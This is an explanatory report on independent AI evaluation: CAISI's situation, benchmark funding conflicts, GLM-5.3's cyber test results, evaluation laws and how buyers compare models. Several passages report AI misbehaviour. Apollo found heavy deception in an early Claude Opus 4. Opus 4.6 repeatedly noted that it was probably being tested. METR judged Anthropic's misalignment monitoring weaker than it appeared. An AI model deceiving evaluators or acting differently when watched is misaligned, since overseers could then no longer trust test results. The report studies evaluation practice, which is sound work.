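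In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, citing two unnamed former officials. AP also reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Besides its regular $10 million, the centre had about $5 million from a federal loan to spend in 2026, according to Transformer.

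### What stopped and what did not

The AP story's claim that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is wrong if taken literally. After the reported order in June, NIST posted CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and, on 24 November, the draft guidance on uplift. NIST's news page also lists new CAISI practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two weeks after the executive order, so CAISI must have tested it while the pause was supposedly in force.

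The publication dates also show no pause. CAISI went 77 days between its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, compared with 73 days between its first and second assessments and 140 days between its second and third. By early December it had gone another 11 weeks without a new assessment, which is also within the range of earlier gaps.

CAISI measured censorship in its 2025 assessments of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, but its GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, security and safeguards, and its two later assessments cover only cybersecurity. Fear of cyberattacks can't explain the omission of censorship results, since they wouldn't help a hacker. CAISI may have lacked time or staff, or officials may have lost interest. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which allows CAISI to leave them out for either reason.

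CAISI also publishes almost nothing about its tests of closed American models. This was already true before June, so the order can't have caused it but may have made a change less likely. Most plausibly, the pause was short or had exceptions for Chinese models. Nobody has published the order, so readers can't tell which.

### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Some people think that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The way CAISI was treated in 2026 is a good argument for the move. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a contest between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have made little difference.

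UK AISI's experience also suggests that closeness can help. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In Transformer's assessment, it has more influence across government than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is active in AI policy, so Transformer is not a neutral observer, but the staffing links are easy to check.

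The critics quoted by AP worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. CAISI could advise the White House without giving it this power. UK AISI's leaders are close to the prime minister, and the institute still published a report on how its own test agents had acted against real people and organisations. Readers could be more confident in CAISI if its director had a fixed term and its staff could publish a summary of each test without political approval. So far the evidence is that officials have withheld findings. Altering them would be worse and much harder to detect, at least for a closed model that nobody else can test in the same way.

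### Whether a US agency can fairly grade Chinese models

CAISI's aims give it a reason to find Chinese models weak, insecure and censored in its comparisons. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, which include encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad and protecting it from adversaries. CAISI's mandate also includes looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

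The likely direction of bias is less obvious in tests of cyberattack ability. A low score for a Chinese model would support the claim that America is ahead, while a high one would support warnings about Chinese open-weight models. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher ExploitBench score than Z.ai itself did, though both used the best of three attempts. This counts against the suspicion that CAISI always marks Chinese models down, but it doesn't rule out an interest in making them look dangerous.

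Fixing the benchmarks in advance can't rule out a bias in the list itself. Public benchmarks are a better answer, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model on them and publish a different score. Eight of the nine in the GLM-5.2 report are public. CAISI developed five of the nine itself, including the private PortBench, and OpenAI developed two. The other two come from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and New York University. A sceptic can therefore remove the suspect tests and see what is left:

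| Benchmarks included | GLM-5.2's average gap to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| All nine | 13.9 points |
| The eight public ones | 10.8 points |
| The four that CAISI did not develop | 15.0 points |

These simple averages hide large differences between benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 is clearly behind in all three. OpenAI's two benchmarks don't seem to favour its own model either, since Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both.

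Agreement with other evaluators is most useful as a check when they have different interests. UK AISI agrees with CAISI about GLM-5.2's cyber skills, but Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the GLM models, but Japan is an American ally too. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, is a more useful check because it gains from good scores. Its results for the model on ExploitBench and two other public tests are close to the evaluators' results.

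Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 is much weaker support. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They may well be right, and they published the result under their names, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and ran the tests in which its own models did better. An outside evaluator would have to repeat the attacks before a buyer could treat the difference as independent evidence.

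CAISI's individual scores seem reasonably trustworthy, but it can still be criticized for being selective about which models it reports on. A reader who knows only its published assessments will know far more about the faults of DeepSeek and GLM than about those of GPT or Claude. CAISI could correct this by publishing the same kind of report on an American model.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Private evaluators are more exposed to financial influence from developers. The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

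In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that its contract had stopped it from revealing sooner that OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. As a further check, Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

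A check like that can detect only a large effect. If a model would solve 25% of problems without any help from leaked solutions, the difference between its scores on 250 ordinary and 50 held-out problems has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Leaked solutions would have to add about 13 points for the difference to be twice its standard error. A smaller advantage could easily be mistaken for chance.

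There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's figure may still have been right, because it came from an earlier version that used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the problem set. But Epoch was willing to publish a disappointing result for its funder's model. The more serious faults were that Epoch kept the funding secret and gave a company it was testing access to the answers.

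Epoch handled a later case better by disclosing that Google DeepMind had paid for the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and Artificial Analysis says that nobody can pay to appear on its public leaderboards. These rules are useful, but each organization wrote its own and can change them.

### Licensing evaluators

Licensing could make some of these rules binding. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, the bill has almost no chance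 of passing in this Congress because of a clause overriding state laws, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors and require the rest to disclose who pays them. It would help less if developers could still choose their auditor, because an auditor that might lose a client has a reason to be lenient. The licensing agency could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers, but it would then have great power over the auditors. If White House officials can pause CAISI's own reports, an auditor whose licence depends on CAISI may hesitate to publish findings those officials dislike.

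A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. Each of those departments has its own interests, so a move would replace one possible conflict with another. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, but would protect publication only if the law also required CAISI to publish.

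The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different outside check on the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

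The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department would pay for the assessors, who would be assessing the standards of the NSA, which is part of that department. The assessors could still catch technical mistakes, which is the proposal's main purpose, but they would be less likely to object in public if the NSA set its threshold too high or too low for political reasons.

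## How AI developers use outside results in their own reports

Most people first see an outside result in a developer's launch post or system card, usually beside the developer's own scores. Before giving a result any weight, a reader has to find out who ran the test. Developers cite four kinds:

| What the developer cites | Who ran the test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a leaderboard | An outside evaluator | The date, the leaderboard's version and the exact model |
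| A finding from pre-deployment testing | An outside evaluator | Which version it tested, for how long, and whether it published its own account |
| A commissioned test | An evaluator the developer hired | Who chose the tasks, and whether the evaluator could have published a bad result |
| A public benchmark | Often the developer itself | The settings, and whether an outsider got a similar score |

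When a developer runs an outside group's benchmark itself, the result is easy to mistake for outside evidence. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on 16 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis ran one of them, a company called Proximal ran another, and the scores for a third came from the benchmark's official evaluation service. According to Z.ai's notes, the company ran most of the others itself.

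GLM-5.3 had mixed results on the two tests that Artificial Analysis and Proximal ran. It had the highest score in the table on GDPval-AA (1769, against 1743 for Anthropic's Fable 5), but it scored 78.1 on FrontierSWE, where a rival scored 88.2. In two of the benchmarks that Z.ai ran itself, it replaced some of the anti-cheating checks with an AI model that looked for cheating, because the checks had rejected honest solutions. This may well be an improvement, but Z.ai changed the rules for its own scores, so they may not be comparable with scores obtained under the original rules.

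### What outside testers were given

A respected evaluator's name in a system card doesn't show how much that evaluator could learn. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version at all. To its credit, Anthropic published the advice, and it wrote that it believed it had largely fixed the cause before release. Apollo's finding therefore applies to a version that customers never used, and the evidence for the fix came from Anthropic.

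Apollo had too little time to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card (2026), Apollo got its first early version on 24 January, 12 days before the release. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without long further experiments, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Someone who only checked whether an outside group had tested the model for deception would have found Apollo's name and wrongly concluded that it had completed an assessment.

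OpenAI gave METR more information about GPT-5 in 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. OpenAI summarized the findings in its system card. METR published a longer account under its own name, but disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it because it drew on confidential information.

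Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a third arrangement. Outside groups could send requests to a preview version for several weeks, but could not examine the model's internals. They chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google then summarized the findings without naming the groups, so readers can't look up the original reports to judge whether the summary is fair.

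The evaluator's own published account is probably the most useful source, because readers can compare it with what the developer says. If there is none, the system card should at least give the model version tested, the test dates and the kind of access the evaluator had.

### How two accurate sets of scores can disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but more like the older GPT-5 on CAISI's suite. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, one of the tests DeepSeek had reported, and reproduced the company's result, so the dispute isn't about the accuracy of DeepSeek's scores.

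CAISI's own scores can support either conclusion. The table separates the three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include (CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) from the other six in CAISI's suite, and gives DeepSeek's average position relative to two American models.

| Compared with | Six other benchmarks | CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.7 points ahead | 15.7 points behind |
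| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 points behind | 35.3 points behind |

A company that published only the first column could truthfully write that its model matched Opus 4.6. The model would also appear close to GPT-5.5, partly because DeepSeek scored 90% or more on four of the six tests, and even a perfect model could beat it by at most ten points on each of those.

CAISI keeps PortBench private, so DeepSeek could not have run it, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used aren't public either. A developer that reports the usual public benchmarks will tend to leave out private ones whatever its motives, so DeepSeek may not have been hiding its weak results.

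CAISI's presentation is also selective. It chose its full suite in advance, but the chart that contrasts its results with DeepSeek's shows only the benchmarks on which DeepSeek was behind. That chart doesn't show that DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. The full table of nine benchmarks in the same report is a better source than either chart.

### What Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.2

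When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it called it the strongest open-source model on "standard coding benchmarks". It also said the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but only "under similar token consumption".

CAISI included both claims in its report. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes cybersecurity. It did not accept the comparison with Anthropic's models, because GLM-5.2 had scored about 18 points below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. If the error on Opus 4.6's score is about the same as on Opus 4.8's, the gap is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

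Z.ai could still defend its claim as worded, because PortBench isn't a standard benchmark and CAISI gave every model the same cap instead of comparing models that had used similar numbers of tokens. The claim may be true of the tests Z.ai had in mind, but a customer who read it as a general statement about programming would have expected too much.

CAISI's report also has a place for the developer's own results on cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards, and CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported none in any of the three areas. Someone who relied on Z.ai's launch material would have had no measurements of whether a stranger could take over the model through an email, and a launch post full of coding scores can make a gap like that easy to miss.

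### GLM-5.3 from August to October 2026

Z.ai did report cyber results for its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

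Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had its best cyber result on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so GLM-5.3's lead over Anthropic's model is about 11 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 1.3, so the three models are practically tied. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind the 78.0% for Anthropic's model.

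News stories disagreed about which Anthropic model this was. Axios called it Fable 5, while eWeek and Reuters called it Mythos 5. Z.ai's page now labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Mythos is a version of Fable without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. A buyer needs to know which model the score belongs to, because Fable 5's safeguards might block much of the work.

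It is also not entirely clear how GLM-5.3 got so good at these tests. On its page, Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them. But training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can raise the score more than it improves the model's other work, so outside tests were particularly useful here.

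CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September and Anthropic's analysis on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues quoted CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They added their own claim that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

*GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, gives another of Anthropic's results. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points with a combined error of about 2.3, so the two models did about equally well. The post also relays a reply from Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert considers this an argument against banning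 open models. It is some evidence that the danger was not immediate, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which model they used.

On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a note comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That conclusion was already out of date, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier. The institute tested the new model and published the results on 30 October. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

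The ExploitBench scores from the three testers can be put side by side. CAISI's come from three separate reports.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4 | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| CAISI | About 61 | 38.1 | 32 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1 | 32.6 | – |

CAISI, Z.ai and the Japanese institute all put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Opus 4.8, and CAISI's and Z.ai's scores for Kimi K3 were almost the same. Z.ai had the most to gain from a large lead over Opus 4.8, but it reported a lead of 14.4 points, while the Japanese institute reported 19.5.

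The institute's larger gap may come from its set-up. After GLM-5.3's first score came out implausibly low, the institute corrected its scaffold and retested both GLM models, but the score it gave for Opus 4.8 was the same as in its 2 October note. The correction raised GLM-5.2's score by a fifth. If it had raised Opus 4.8's score by the same proportion, that model would have scored about 39, close to the figures from Z.ai and CAISI, and the gap would have shrunk to 13 points. The old settings may already have suited Opus 4.8, however, so only a test with the corrected scaffold could show whether its score would rise.

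Two more evaluators reached compatible conclusions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 also set a record for open-weight models in Irregular's simulated attacks and, according to Pogorelec, refused none of the tasks. The lack of refusals fits Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards only loosely, because it doesn't show how GLM-5.3 responds to openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 had refused such requests while also accepting exploit work.

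The testers had different interests:

- Z.ai is a listed company. CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so it badly needs investors to believe in its models.
- Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own Mythos models. A dangerous rival without good safeguards supports that decision.
- CAISI could have reasons to welcome either a low or a high cyber score for a Chinese model.
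- Japan's institute advises people who defend computer systems, and wants to use such results to help them decide which flaws to repair first. Its second report overturned its own four-week-old conclusion, which suggests that it wasn't defending a position.

Since these interests differ, the agreement on capability is strong evidence. The evidence on safeguards is weaker, because the only measured bypass rates come from a competitor. None of the ExploitBench results shows that GLM-5.3 can break into a real computer through a browser. The Japanese institute stresses that it tested only Chrome's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other protections.

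Repeating such a test is fairly cheap. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679 and took about 74 hours. A company that wants to rely on a developer's score for an open-weight model could pay to repeat the test, provided it has someone who can recognize a faulty set-up.

### Reviewing an argument instead of a score

Benchmarks can't test some of a developer's claims. Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own aims was low. METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

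An argument like this can rest on three grounds: the models may be unable to cause a catastrophe, they may not be inclined to, or the company's safeguards may catch them if they try. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were unable to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

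The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but misleading. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the low-risk conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's agreement about the July models therefore doesn't automatically apply to the more capable Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have found the mistake by reading more carefully. The main advantage of a review with confidential access is that it can catch such mistakes, though readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see.

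When a developer cites an outside review, the reviewer's reasons matter as well as the verdict. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion but rejects two of the three grounds for it gives the developer much less support than one who accepts all three.

### What the law requires

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose outside evaluation, without requiring them to arrange it. The European Union's code of practice goes further, but signing it is voluntary.

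| Rule | Start | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Signatories commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions |

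Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so, but the requirement is still useful because it makes that fact public.

New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can examine whether a company's safety procedures work, but it is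 too infrequent to replace tests of each model. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but lets the developers do the testing themselves. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds a commitment to use qualified independent evaluators. But a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exceptions are reasonable, since there are few qualified evaluators, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

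The revenue threshold also leaves out some developers of capable models. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and has doubled its revenue every year since 2022. At that pace it would earn about $210 million in 2026, less than half of New York's threshold.

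## How buyers use independent evaluations to choose a model

The disclosure and audit laws for AI developers mostly concern catastrophic risk, so a buyer learns little from them about whether a model can process insurance claims or maintain a payroll program. Public test results help more, but they can settle only some of the decisions in a purchase.

| Step | What outside results can settle | What they can't |
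|---|---|---|
| State the task and the unacceptable failures | Which failures testers have already seen | Which failures the buyer can live with |
| Drop models that are too weak | Which models are far behind | Which of the leaders is best |
| Check security and safeguards | How the tested version responds to known attacks | How the buyer's own host and tools change that |
| Compare cost per completed task | Typical prices and token use | What the buyer's own failures and checks cost |
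| Run a private test | Which settings are a sensible start | Whether the model can do the buyer's job |
| Repeat when the model changes | Whether a new model deserves a test | Whether to switch |

### Stating the task

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read claims that arrive by email, fill in a record for each and draft a reply. It might require 85% of the records to be correct, and rule out any model that sends one customer's details to another. Leaks need a separate limit because a model can have a high average score and still leak. A leaderboard that counts only correct records would rank a model that gets 95% of them right but leaks someone's details in one case out of 100 above a model that gets 90% right and never leaks.

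Buyers do best to write these limits down before looking at any scores, because someone who already has a favourite model can usually find a criterion that it meets.

### Making a shortlist

An aggregate index is good at identifying models that are far behind. The insurer could rule out any model that scores clearly below the one it already uses, after checking that the index includes tasks at least somewhat like its own.

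An index is much less useful for choosing among the leaders. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries and 500 programming tasks. It ranked all the entries 5,000 times, each time on a new random draw of 268 tasks. The two entries tied for first place on the real leaderboard, with 79.2%, came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. The paper put 13 entries in the top tier because their plausible ranks overlapped.

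The insurer could treat those 13 as a shortlist and choose among them by price or security, though a benchmark with more tasks might show that some are better than others. Each entry also includes the scaffold that its makers used, so a buyer who runs the same model in different software may not get the same score.

### Matching security results to the version and host

The insurer's model will read emails from strangers, so its resistance to hijacking matters more to the insurer than whether it refuses to write malware. The insurer can use published results to rule out models that are vulnerable to well-known attacks, but those results apply fully only to the set-up the evaluator tested.

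| How the buyer runs the model | Closest published results | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on its own servers | CAISI's tests of downloaded weights | Attacks through the buyer's own tools, and any modified copy of the model |
| Open-weight model through the developer or another host | The same tests, but less closely | Hijacking and refusals, since the host may use other filters or settings |
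| Closed model as sold to the public | CAISI's security and safeguard tests, with filters on | Refusals of legitimate work |

Even a perfect match leaves out things a buyer needs to know, such as where the host stores customers' data and whether it trains models on that data. The insurer has to settle these points in the contract.

### CAISI's cost comparison

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task. CAISI therefore compared the cost of whole tasks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

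This makes the comparison fair to DeepSeek on ability, but the price filter could exclude models that cost less per task. A model that costs twice as much per token but uses a third as many tokens would be cheaper to use, yet CAISI would have dropped it before measuring its cost per task.

When comparing costs, CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. Otherwise, a model that gave up quickly on hard tasks would look cheap, and one that solved them after a long effort would look expensive. But this method leaves out failed attempts, which buyers also pay for.

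DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because CAISI's method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Five of the seven remaining benchmarks consist of short-answer questions, so the comparison is of little use to a buyer who wants an agent for long programming jobs.

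The mix of tokens alone can reverse the result. CAISI used the developers' own prices, here in dollars per million tokens:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| Cached input | 0.0145 | 0.075 |
| Output | 3.48 | 4.50 |

Cached input is text that the servers have processed recently, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but only about a fifth as much for cached input.

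Suppose two jobs each produce 50,000 output tokens. In the first, the model reads many new documents, using 200,000 new input tokens and 1 million cached ones. In the second, it works for a long time on a few files, using 20,000 new input tokens and 2 million cached ones.

| Cost | First job, DeepSeek | First job, GPT-5.4 mini | Second job, DeepSeek | Second job, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
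| New input | $0.348 | $0.150 | $0.035 | $0.015 |
| Cached input | $0.015 | $0.075 | $0.029 | $0.150 |
| Output | $0.174 | $0.225 | $0.174 | $0.225 |
| Total | $0.54 | $0.45 | $0.24 | $0.39 |

DeepSeek costs 19% more on the first job and 39% less on the second. The two models would cost the same on the first job if it had only about 113,000 tokens of new input.

These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens, but they rarely do. If DeepSeek produced twice as much output on the second job, its cost would rise to $0.41 and it would lose its price advantage. The DeepSeek prices are also for the company's own service, whereas CAISI tested the model on CAISI's servers. Buyers may therefore be unable to get that price and those security results in the same product.

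### From cost per attempt to cost per completed task

If a buyer can recognize a failure and try again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose one model costs $0.24 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $0.39 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first is slightly cheaper, at $0.40 per completed task against $0.43. But if an employee has to check every attempt, at $5 a time, the first model costs $8.73 per completed task and the second $5.99. For work that people check, the success rate often matters far more than the price of tokens.

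Some evaluators publish enough data for buyers to roughly estimate the cost of each successful result. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists an accuracy of 65.0% on the company's index, a cost of $2.08 per test and a running time of 1,122 seconds. If accuracy is roughly the share of tests passed, each success costs about $3.20. The running time of almost 19 minutes would be fine for an insurer that answers claims overnight, but too slow for a business that answers customers in a chat window.

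### Running a private test

The insurer can test the shortlisted models, with the software and settings it intends to use, on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. The test should include awkward claims, such as one with a missing page or one where two customers have the same name.

Since every model handles the same claims, the insurer can compare the models claim by claim. Suppose that, out of 60 claims, two models both get 40 right and eight wrong. Model A alone is right on nine, and model B alone is right on three. A's score is ten percentage points higher, but the models differ on only 12 claims, and equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. With 200 claims and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 10, and the probability would fall to about 0.2%.

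Detecting rare failures takes even more cases. A model that leaks customer details in 1% of claims would still get through 100 claims without a leak 37% of the time. It takes about 300 claims without a leak to bring that probability down to 5%. If the insurer can't collect that many, it is probably safer to have a person approve each reply.

Keeping the cases private protects against contamination, but the best of several scores still tends to be too high, as Xu and colleagues point out. If five models would each get 70% of claims right in the long run and their errors were independent, the highest score on a sample of 50 would average about 77%. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller.

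A buyer can correct for this by using half of the cases to choose the model and the other half to measure it. When Xu and colleagues did this with public benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

### Repeating the test

A company that keeps its own test ready can judge a new model quickly. Semgrep, which sells software that looks for security flaws in code, ran GLM-5.3 on its own flaw-detection benchmark the day Z.ai announced the model. It reported in a blog post the same day that GLM-5.3 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost much less (Semgrep, 2026). Because the result comes from a vendor and concerns its own kind of work, it is better as an example of this practice than as evidence about GLM-5.3.

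Not every new model justifies retesting. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leading score in their snapshot by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. Switching models after every new record would have meant switching more than once a month, often for a gain that might not be real. A better reason to retest is a new model that is clearly ahead on relevant tests or much cheaper.

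A change in the product already in use is a stronger reason to retest. The developer may update the model without changing its name, the host may switch to a lower numerical precision, or the buyer's own staff may alter the prompt. The old test results then come from a different system than the one in use. The insurer would need to rerun the same cases, plus some new ones in case the developer has trained on the cases the insurer sent earlier.

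### How the US government buys

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, runs a platform called USAi where agencies can try AI models free of charge. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

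CAISI agreed in March to help with the testing. MeriTalk reported that its work includes hands-on testing and choosing and interpreting benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring how well a system performs once an agency uses it. "Pre-deployment" here means before an agency starts using a system, which may be long after the model's public release.

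The plan is sensible because it covers performance in agencies' real work, which general benchmarks don't measure. In early December, however, NIST's list of CAISI publications included the agreement but no procurement guidelines resulting from it. The agencies may be using unpublished guidelines, but other buyers can't learn from those.

GSA also has a new contract clause for language model purchases, in force since 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause gives the government the right to run its own automated assessments, including for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate within seven calendar days. Private buyers could ask for a similar warning so they know when to repeat their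 tests.

Neither Will nor the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes any role for CAISI's findings in the clause, so a CAISI report doesn't appear to qualify or disqualify a model automatically. A model's origin can matter regardless of its scores, because the clause includes requirements on foreign control. Prime contractors don't have to pass these requirements on to subcontractors for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only open weights don't get this exception.

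### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme

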